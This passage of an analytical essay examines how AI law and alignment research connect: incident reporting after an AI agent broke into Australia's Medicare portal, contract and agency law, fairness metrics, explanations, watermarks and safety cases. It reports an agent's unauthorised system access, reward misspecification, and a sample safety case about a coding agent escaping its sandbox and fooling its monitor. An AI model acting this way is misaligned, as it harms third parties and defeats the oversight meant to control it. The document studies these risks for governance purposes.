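In November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The one on mandatory reporting with deadlines is only to "consider" it, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) shows. That recommendation lists "misaligned behaviour" among the reportable events. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date, although headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator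 after OpenAI breach* (2026) made the reporting duty sound settled. The government did not publish the review's findings.

Other plans would supply more of the missing parts. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government wants legislation in 2027 and a regulator that can impose "significant penalties". The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. This would be narrower than the strict liability that Cooper and colleagues recommend, because a company could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions.

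Australia is not unusual. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now decide what to report after such incidents, when and how. Reporting laws elsewhere have not closed this gap. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about it, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

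In a different case, Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put an official in charge of designing a process for doing so. Federal agencies published guidance soon afterwards, but it was voluntary. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the rules on AI, including mandatory incident reporting, independent verification, a power to stop, and liability and redress. Together, these measures would give a forum much of what Bovens's definition requires.

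Nothing in the Medicare correspondence suggests that OpenAI would have written sooner if its researchers had read Bovens. Companies employ lawyers who know about disclosure duties, and Australia had not created one for this situation. The concept of accountability helps identify what was missing, but the case is not evidence that anything was lost because researchers ignored each other.

### Legal ideas that did reach alignment research

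Some researchers have brought legal ideas into alignment work. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares a model's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, to a contract. A reward function cannot list everything its designer cares about, just as a contract cannot cover every situation.

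Their example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in the way. Suppose the robot can carry 60 boxes an hour by knocking the vase over, or 50 by going around it. Each box is worth $1 to the owner, and the vase is worth $500. If the reward is one point per box, the robot scores 60 by breaking the vase and 50 by going around it. Its training therefore favours breaking the vase, even though the owner would lose $440 that way and gain $50 if the robot went around.

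A human worker would walk around the vase even if the contract didn't mention it. Courts, customs and the disapproval of others fill the gaps in human contracts, and workers learn to predict what these would require. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that aligned systems will need something similar, which makes alignment partly a question about institutions. The Medicare agent faced the same kind of gap. A human assistant asked to research medical spending would not need to be told not to break into a government portal.

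Noam Kolt, one of the governance scholars who worked on early dangerous-capability tests, draws on the law of agency in *Governing AI Agents*. This law deals with people who act on behalf of others, and with the problems that arise because an agent knows things the principal does not, has discretion, and may be disloyal or delegate the work to someone else. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts that they will work well for software that acts very fast and in ways people cannot easily interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activity visible and to assign liability for it. The Medicare breach supports his point about visibility, since OpenAI documented it only after a review of billions of past runs.

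*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their users tell them to. It warns of "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their users but willing to commit crimes for them. An agent could be perfectly aligned with its user and still be dangerous to everyone else. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. They are especially concerned about agents that work for governments.

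Giving software duties could encourage the scapegoating that Nissenbaum warned about. If the agent had a duty not to enter the Medicare portal, OpenAI could say that the agent broke the law and the company did not. The proposal avoids this only if the people and companies behind the agent remain liable. An agent would also have to recognise when access to a system is unauthorised, which is a hard technical problem and a question on which lawyers sometimes disagree.

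All three works describe things alignment researchers can build or study: systems that learn norms, records of what agents do, and agents that refuse unlawful instructions. Bovens's definition offers them less to build because it mostly concerns powers that only institutions can grant. This may be part of why alignment researchers adopted legal ideas about contracts and agents more readily than his idea of a forum.

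### Whether alignment research should leave accountability to institutions

Alignment researchers could reply that they are right to leave accountability to others. They have no authority to create a regulator or decide who should pay damages, and a company that designed its own forum would probably make it lenient. Accountability also mostly comes after the event, so it would be of little use if a catastrophe left nobody able to demand an explanation, which is the kind of outcome many alignment researchers most want to prevent.

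This is convincing for judgement and consequences, but less so for explanation and questioning, because engineers decide early on what a system will record. If a developer keeps no log of an agent's actions, no court can recover one later. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when two communities simply divide the work between them, both may neglect problems at the boundary.

Technical work could have shortened only part of the delay in the Medicare case. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the incident, and better monitoring could have reduced that. At least 29 more passed before the company told anyone in the Australian government. Shortening that period needed a deadline and a penalty, which no advance in scalable oversight would provide. Shortening the last nine days needed a better procedure within the government.

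Writing the deadline would still require both kinds of knowledge. If Australia makes companies report "misaligned behaviour", lawyers will have to turn a research term into a definition that a company can apply to billions of runs. A company whose monitoring flags one in a million of two billion runs would have 2,000 incidents to report, probably more than a new regulator could investigate. If the law instead covered only proven harm to a third party, the company might not have to report an agent that tried and failed to break into a hospital.

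## Fairness tests, explanation duties and watermarks: where rules and methods do not match

Programmers who write software to detect discrimination have to turn law into a calculation, the reverse of a lawyer turning a research term such as "misaligned behaviour" into part of a reporting duty. The best-documented example is the four-fifths rule, which researchers on fair machine learning took from American employment law. This example involves law and AI ethics research rather than alignment, but alignment researchers could make the same mistake with any legal standard they try to build into a model.

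### What the four-fifths rule measures

US law forbids deliberate discrimination at work. It also forbids some practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group without good reason, which lawyers call disparate impact. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued joint guidelines on how employers select staff (EEOC, 1978). Under these guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

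Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a hiring test, and the employer selects 60 of the men and 45 of the women. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, below 0.8. If the test treated men and women alike, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so the result deserves a closer look.

The ratio means very little when the numbers are small. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* gives the example of a firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women. The ratio is 0.67, but if the firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have pointed to discrimination against men. A firm that fills five jobs from two groups of ten can never pass, because the closest split is three to two, which gives 0.67.

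The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. In another of Raghavan and Kim's examples, an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails with a ratio of 0.75. One that hires 90% and 73% passes with 0.81, even though it rejects Black applicants at 2.7 times the rate of white applicants.

The agencies knew the rule was crude. Under the same paragraph of the guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to Californian guidance of 1972. By one participant's account, 80% was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The rule also spared officials from statistical tests that they had no practical way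 to run.

### What follows a low ratio in court

A ratio below four-fifths does not establish that an employer broke the law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, a disparate impact case has three steps. In the first, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. Courts usually rely on tests of statistical significance at this step, and Raghavan and Kim conclude that a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it.

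The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In the example of 60 men and 45 women, the employer might show that people with higher test scores make fewer dangerous mistakes at work. If that defence succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it equally well with less disparity. A second test could qualify if it predicts mistakes just as accurately but selects 55 men and 50 women, a ratio of 0.91. Raghavan and Kim note that very few claimants win this way.

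### How the guideline became a metric

Computer scientists turned the first step into a definition. In an earlier version of the same paper, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) examine a formula that Feldman and colleagues published in 2015. Under this formula, data have "disparate impact" if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is 80% or less of the majority's.

Watkins and colleagues show that this formula changes the guideline in several ways. It turns evidence that would lead an agency to look further into the definition of disparate impact. It extends a rule of thumb for employment to any decision with a good and a bad outcome, such as a loan or bail. It also compares the minority with the majority, while the guideline compares each group with the group that has the highest rate.

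The last change can reverse a result. Suppose an employer selects 50% of majority applicants, 70% of group A applicants and 45% of group B applicants. The formula compares B with the majority and gives 0.90, which passes. The guideline compares B with A and gives 0.64, which is evidence of adverse impact. The majority's ratio of 0.71 is also too low under the guideline, but the formula would not detect this.

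Software spread the metric. Watkins and colleagues reviewed seven fairness toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. Audit-AI's documentation called this threshold "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another toolkit, Aequitas, applied it to other measures, such as the false positive rate. Two commercial products used it in finance, where different rules apply.

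The researchers cite more than 600,000 toolkit downloads as a sign of the possible harm. But about 58% of those were of Microsoft's Fairlearn, the only toolkit that neither used the name "disparate impact" nor suggested a threshold. The other three toolkits with published figures had about 284,000 downloads combined. Even so, Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none, and used the 80% threshold from IBM's toolkit instead.

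This is a clear case of translation failure. Watkins and colleagues warn that companies may make legal claims their software cannot support, but the 2022 version of their paper does not identify an employer that lost a case or an applicant who lost a job because of such claims.

### When passing the test becomes the goal

Raghavan, a computer scientist, and Kim, a legal scholar, point out another problem, which would remain even if the software implemented the guideline perfectly. Courts use statistical tests to review how an employer treated real applicants, whereas developers use them in advance as a target. Developers may instruct an algorithm to find the most accurate model whose selection ratio is at least four-fifths, or remove data from a model and rebuild it until it passes.

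A model can pass a test that compares selection rates without being fair or useful. One that selects people at random from both groups will tend to pass, but it predicts nothing. A developer can also pass by choosing a cut-off score at which the groups' rates are equal. Suppose a screening tool selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, a perfect ratio of 1, but nine of its ten highest scores belong to men. An employer that interviews from the top of the list will still see mostly men.

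Developers can also manipulate the result through their choice of test data. If a model selects too few women, its developer can add well-qualified women to the test data, which improves the ratio without changing the model. Even an honest developer has to guess who will apply, and a model that passes with applicants in New York may fail with applicants in Atlanta.

Raghavan and Kim want to keep these tests. Comparing selection rates does not depend on past judgements of who was a good employee, which may be biased. The tests also encourage companies to look for equally accurate models with smaller disparities. But developers usually have data on how past employees performed, so Raghavan and Kim suggest that they also check whether predictions are equally accurate for each group. A court looking back cannot do this, because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed.

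### The legal position since 2025

The law behind the metric has since become less settled. An executive order of April 2025, summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), directs all agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026, when its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects whatever the employer's likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race.

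On this view, employers only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and disparities matter only as a sign of probable intentional discrimination. The software departs from the traditional three steps by ending the inquiry at a low ratio, while the opinion departs in the opposite direction, because it would make a low ratio much easier for an employer to explain.

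Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable. The EEOC also plans to rescind the guidelines. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency expected to issue a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. If the guidelines are rescinded, the three steps will remain because they are part of the statute, and private claimants and state agencies could still use them.

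The main new risk for developers comes from adjusting a model to pass the test. Raghavan and Kim report that many techniques for equalising selection rates use each person's race or sex directly, and that developers already worried this was discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If courts agree, an employer that adjusts a hiring model until it reaches 0.8, hoping to avoid liability, could be liable for the adjustment itself.

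### What EU law means by an explanation

The law required explanations before researchers had clearly defined what an explanation should be. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. For some decisions that involve high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The July 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for such systems until December 2027.

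In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified the GDPR right in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

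The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, a team from law, ethics and machine learning, had proposed such explanations for the GDPR in 2017, so here a legal standard and a technical method nearly matched.

The match is still incomplete, because one decision can have many true counterfactuals. Suppose a lender gives two points for every €100 of monthly income and five for every year at the same address, and requires 60 points. An applicant with a recorded monthly income of €2,000 and two years at the same address gets 40 + 10 = 50 points. The lender can truthfully say that two more years at the address would have been enough, or that another €500 of monthly income would have been. If the applicant really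 earns €2,600 and the lender's records are wrong, only the second explanation helps expose the mistake.

Other methods score how much each piece of data contributed to a result. For complex models, these scores often come from a simpler approximation of the model, so they may not describe the procedure "actually" used, which is what the court requires. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that two popular explanation methods rely on, so the methods gave innocent-looking explanations. A company acting in good faith would not do this, but a regulator cannot accept such an explanation as proof of good faith.

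Policymakers had seldom dealt with these distinctions. In *Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), Luca Nannini, Agathe Balayn and Adam Leon Smith reviewed official communications, reports, regulations and standards from the EU, the US and the UK, and found that they often relied on coarse ideas of what an explanation is. This was likely because officials saw explanations mainly as a tool for managing risk, and because there was no consensus on what makes an explanation valid or how feasible it is to provide one to different people.

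The second reason makes it hard to blame policymakers alone, since they could not have copied a standard that researchers had not agreed on. Nannini and colleagues recommend that rules address what counts as an explanation, whether it is feasible and usable, and who is accountable for providing it. Their review predates both the final AI Act and the 2025 ruling. The ruling meets some of their recommendations, but it leaves companies to choose a method and courts to judge the result case by case.

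### Watermarks and the duty to label

A watermark is a hidden signal that marks text, images or sound as the product of an AI system. Laws that require one depend on a method that works outside the laboratory. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, a 2024 position paper by Anka Reuel, Lisa Soder and colleagues, surveyed policy documents from public institutions in the EU, the US and China. It found significant gaps between what the proposed measures would require technically and what existing tools could do, and called for more research on the missing tools and more technical staff in government. Its examples show that such gaps exist, but not what share of all policies have them.

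Text watermarks show why the gap is hard to close. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a method that uses the preceding token to divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who knows the rule can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 70%. A 200-token passage then has about 140 green tokens, compared with 100 expected in unmarked text. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7, so the excess is more than five standard deviations. Fewer than one in ten million unmarked passages would have that many green tokens.

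The signal weakens quickly if the text is short or somebody rewrites it. A watermarked message of 20 tokens would have 14 green ones, but about 6% of unmarked messages of the same length would have at least that many. If a paraphrasing tool leaves the watermark intact in only half of the 200 tokens, about 120 are green. A university that treated 120 green tokens as proof would wrongly accuse almost 30 of every 10,000 students who wrote their own passages.

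Watermarking works at scale when nobody tries to defeat it. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that it had tested a text watermark, SynthID-Text, on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini models without a noticeable loss of quality. But *Watermarks in the Sand*, by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, argues that no watermark can resist every determined attacker. If an attacker can judge the quality of a text and make small random changes to it, they can keep only the changes that preserve quality. Eventually the text is just as good but has almost no connection to the original, and the watermark is gone. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers may not need an attack, since they can often switch off the software that adds the watermark.

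The AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost, content type and the state of the art. The duty took effect in August 2026, though amendments made that July gave providers of systems already on the market a few more months. The first draft of the accompanying code of practice, from December 2025, stated that no single technique was sufficient and called for several layers, including watermarks and signed metadata. Metadata can record where a file came from, but it often disappears when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file to another site.

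The EU's lawmakers allowed for the possibility that the method was not ready by keeping the researchers' main condition in general terms, as they did for evaluations with "the state of the art". But the wording does not specify how robust a text watermark has to be, and a provider could argue that very little is feasible for short texts. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 avoids the hardest part of the problem by requiring hidden marks in images, video and audio but not in text.

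### Who dropped the conditions, and what it cost

| Case | Condition at risk | Who left it out | Who pointed it out | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | A low ratio is only a first sign | Computer scientists and toolkit makers | Watkins and colleagues, Raghavan and Kim | Misleading software, but no identified victim |
| Explanations | Who needs the explanation, and how faithful it must be | Policymakers, without an agreed research standard to follow | Nannini and colleagues, and in part the EU court | A long legal dispute over what one customer could learn |
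| Watermarks | People can remove the mark | Nobody entirely, in the EU's case | Computer scientists, including Zhang and colleagues | An uncertain duty for providers and false confidence for readers who trust the label |

Misreading the four-fifths rule was the easiest of these failures to avoid, because the guideline's exceptions are in the same paragraph as the ratio. The EEOC tried to correct the misunderstanding in 2023, but by then programmers had been downloading software with the 80% threshold for years. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how existing rules might apply to AI hiring tools, and Raghavan and Kim report that it again described four-fifths as a rule of thumb that cannot replace a test of statistical significance.

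The explanation case had the clearest consequence for an individual, a customer whose case reached the EU court in 2022 and took almost three years to decide. But a more precise law might not have prevented the dispute, since the company also relied on trade secrecy. Better contact between lawmakers and researchers could produce a more realistic standard for watermarks, such as a stated error rate for passages above a certain length, though someone could still remove the watermark.

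## Institutions that have brought technical and governance researchers together

Writing a realistic legal standard for watermarks requires engineers who know how watermarks fail and lawyers who know what a court can enforce. Several institutions now bring both together or employ both. Most are less than four years old, and much of the evidence about them comes from the people who run them.

An institution of this kind has succeeded if it changes a rule or a research agenda, if one community adopts a concept from the other without dropping the conditions attached to it, or if people from both communities keep writing together after the project that introduced them ends. Attendance figures don't measure any of these outcomes. Testimony from officials who used the work is better evidence, and a published text that anyone can compare with an earlier one is better still.

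### Government institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes its work as research that enables the governance of advanced AI. Its senior staff have come from both technical and governance research. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, trained as a governance scholar.

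Some of the institute's research has passed peer review, including a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people. The institute also produces measurements that officials can use directly. For example, it estimates that recent open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The clearest sign of the institute's influence on policy came on November 30, 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior members of parliament that humans must stay in control of AI, and read out parts of a letter from the institute. Byrne, the MP who questioned him on AI, published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns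 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

Burnham announced four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office also promises to create a Cabinet committee on AI and to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

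Burnham credited the institute with helping to bring this about. He speaks as a user of the institute, but he also runs the government that funds it. The letter had reached him only the day before, and he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He also mentioned conversations with AI companies and other leaders, and Byrne notes that the principles echo a report his own committee had published two weeks earlier. The institute was therefore one influence among several, and so far the result is a set of commitments rather than a rule.

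Burnham read the uncertainty in the institute's main condition aloud to the committee, but that day's press release left it out and quoted him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Although the omission appears to have had no consequences, it shows how easily a hedge can be lost even when the scientists work for the government.

The United States set up a similar institute around the same time, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models, and later that year it and the British institute jointly tested models from both companies. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and directed it towards national security and standards. Officials have reportedly since told it to pause its public reports, so outsiders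 have little evidence of whether it still connects the two kinds of research.

### Drafting the EU Code together

The EU chose outside experts to write its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical measures to reduce it, and governance measures. These leaders included computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, the copyright scholar Alexander Peukert and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society could comment. The chairs wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and published the final text in July 2025.

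The Code is probably the best result from any of these institutions, judged by whether conditions survive. Its evaluation requirements include the conditions that the AI Act left to "the state of the art". Both texts are public, so readers can check this without relying on the organisers' account.

Ze Shen Chin, a researcher on AI standards, compared the Code with the EU's formal standards for AI in a talk summarised in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026). European standards bodies began work in 2021 and missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Commission convened the Code's drafters in September 2024 and confirmed on August 1, 2025 that the text was adequate, one day before the duties took effect. Chin argues that standards bodies must trade speed against consensus, specificity and enforcement, and are usually slow as a result.

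The comparison is useful but slightly favors the Code, which was more than two months late under the AI Act's deadline of May 2, 2025. The formal standards also cover a different set of systems, and national delegations have to agree on them, whereas the Code's chairs could overrule the people who commented. Expert chairs may have made the Code faster mainly because they needed fewer people's consent.

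Companies have changed some of their documents because of the Code. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that explains how its practices match the Code and California's law. Meta refused to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Campaign groups including Corporate Europe Observatory complained in 2025 that the drafters had given model developers closer access than civil society had, partly through separate workshops. The usual defence is that drafters cannot write workable rules about a training process without asking the people who run it, which is a reason to hold the workshops but not to exclude critics from them.

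### Shared scientific assessments

The International AI Safety Report summarises research for governments on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Governments commissioned it at the first AI safety summit in 2023, and Bengio chairs it. Nearly 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report does not recommend policies, so it can influence policy only through people who draw on it in their own writing.

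A report with so many readers can also spread a mistake. An early paper on safety cases for AI (evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) suggested that reviewers also consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. The International AI Safety Report repeated the suggestion. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that British defence authorities had already considered and rejected risk cases. The people who proposed risk cases had also meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. The report therefore passed on the idea without its history, though Feakins and colleagues name no decision that went wrong as a result.

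The UN General Assembly created a second body of this kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. They do not cover military uses of AI. Climate scientists who helped write assessments for governments are among those cited most in policy documents, so membership could bring AI researchers similar attention. But the General Assembly appointed the members only in February 2026, over American objections, and it is too early to attribute any rule to their work.

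### Placing technical people in government

Fellowships bring technical experts, rather than their papers, into policy institutions. TechCongress has placed people with technical backgrounds in congressional offices since 2016. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places fellows with expertise in AI and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The programmes generally pay the fellows, so an office can get an engineer it could not otherwise afford.

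Most evidence of the programmes' effects comes from their own accounts of what their fellows went on to do. These accounts cannot show what would have happened without the fellows, because the offices that request one are usually already interested in technology. A programme could run a better test when offices request more fellows than it can supply. If 60 suitable offices requested 20 fellows, it could pick 20 of the offices at random, then have outside reviewers who did not know which were picked check all 60 offices' AI bills for technical errors. Neither programme appears to have tried this.

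Donors are the main source of controversy. Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon's fellows were working on AI policy and that its money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows what to think. That may well be true, but a programme can still favour one outlook through the fellows it chooses.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they produce | What followed | Best evidence |
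|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Civil servants, including alignment and governance researchers | Model tests, research, advice | Political commitments; a new research agenda on safety cases | A prime minister's testimony; research by others that builds on its work |
| US CAISI | Technical and policy staff in the Commerce Department | Model tests, standards work | Testing agreements with companies | Its own reports, now reportedly on hold |
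| EU Code working groups | Expert chairs, companies, academics, civil society | A detailed code that companies may sign | Changed company frameworks | The published texts |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 experts, government nominees | Summaries of research | Wider use of some concepts, including a rejected one | Critics who traced a citation |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | A yearly report | Too early to say | None yet |
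| Horizon and TechCongress | Fellows with technical expertise | Staff work in government | Unknown | The programmes' own accounts |

### How safety cases reached AI

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that before then, safety in industries such as energy and transport mostly meant following design rules. After a series of accidents, critics argued that a company could follow every rule without considering how its plant might fail. A safety case makes the company responsible for arguing that its plant is safe. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain prohibited offshore operators from running an installation until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

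The method reached AI through a handful of papers. In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors described how developers could argue that an advanced system was safe. Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published a paper on safety cases that October. The UK institute added safety cases to its research agenda that year, and its researchers then wrote sample arguments, one that a model could not carry out serious cyberattacks and another that safeguards would contain a model even if it was misaligned. Feakins and colleagues show that these arguments built directly on Clymer's framework, and that the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report both relied on the two 2024 papers to define the term. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had meanwhile mentioned safety cases in their own frameworks.

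OpenAI adopted safety cases in two steps. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because engineers understand aircraft and reactors better than new AI models. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented safety cases as part of the company's process, along with a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

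The idea spread through people changing jobs as well as through papers. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025 to co-lead its work on safety cases, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Tomek Korbak was the lead author of the institute's sample argument about containing a misaligned model, and later joined OpenAI too.

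### A small safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company wants its engineers to use a new coding agent that runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | 500 engineers use the agent for six weeks without internet access; retraining it requires a new safety case |
| Objective | Of all attempts to leave the sandbox, at most 1 in 100 succeeds unnoticed |
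| Arguments | The sandbox stops nearly all attempts, and a monitor notices nearly all the rest |
| Evidence | The agent failed to escape in 60 trials; the monitor caught 57 of 60 staged escapes |

With no successful escapes in 60 independent trials, the company can be 95% confident that the true escape rate is below about 5%. The monitor missed 3 of 60 staged escapes, also 5%. If the two safeguards fail independently, at most 0.25% of attempts (0.05 × 0.05) succeed unnoticed, and the company meets its objective.

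A reviewer could then ask why the safeguards would fail independently. An agent clever enough to escape may also know how to fool the monitor. In the worst case, the monitor misses every real escape, and up to 5% of attempts succeed unnoticed, five times the limit. The test results are the same in both calculations, so the weakness is in the argument that connects them to the objective. That weakness is much easier to find because the company had to write the argument down.

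More ambitious objectives depend even more on argument. In one illustration, Buhl and colleagues limit the chance that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths to one in ten million per year. To show with 95% confidence, from experience alone, that a system meets this limit, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Testing could not supply that, so the developer would have to rely almost entirely on reasoning about why the system is safe.

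### What the method kept and what it lost

Alignment researchers kept the core of the method. The developer has to show that the system is safe enough, and reviewers should assume it isn't until the argument convinces them. The argument has to reach a conclusion about the outcome, so saying that the company followed good practice isn't enough. The argument applies only within a stated scope.

Feakins and colleagues, whose paper combines safety engineering and law, think the researchers lost much of the rest. They mainly object that the AI versions start too late. Engineers begin a safety case while designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. They list the ways the system could cause harm, change the design to reduce those risks, and record why each change was enough. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests confirm this.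 The early AI papers mostly focused on whether a finished model showed dangerous behaviour. For the coding agent, a full safety case would also explain which hacking material the company removed from the training data, what it did when an early version tried to escape, and who would respond to an alarm in week five.

Some of their objections concern details. In the institute's argument about cyberattacks, one claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Another paper proposed turning good arguments into fixed standards, although safety cases spread partly because fixed standards had failed. Such changes can mislead later readers. One group of AI researchers dismissed safety cases as inadequate because they understood the method to let a developer stop testing after making one convincing argument. Safety engineers would also reject a method that allowed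 this. Feakins and colleagues suspect that the researchers had learned about safety cases from the AI versions.

Feakins and colleagues show that the AI versions differ from the original method, but not that any model is less safe as a result. Buhl and colleagues did mention arguments that begin before development, and used deployment only as their main example. They also report that most practitioners consider the original method effective but that there is little empirical evidence for this, and they cite a 2021 paper by Habli, one of their later critics.

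Safety cases have failed before. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, objects to safety cases for AI on similar grounds, arguing that developers should collect evidence instead of building a case for a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development, so the objection applies to bad safety cases.

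OpenAI's guidelines include some of what the earlier papers left out. They apply before and during training and cover training methods, the sandbox and monitoring. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. After one team writes the safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report. Senior leaders then review both documents, and each leader can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff do not respond to a high-priority alarm in time.

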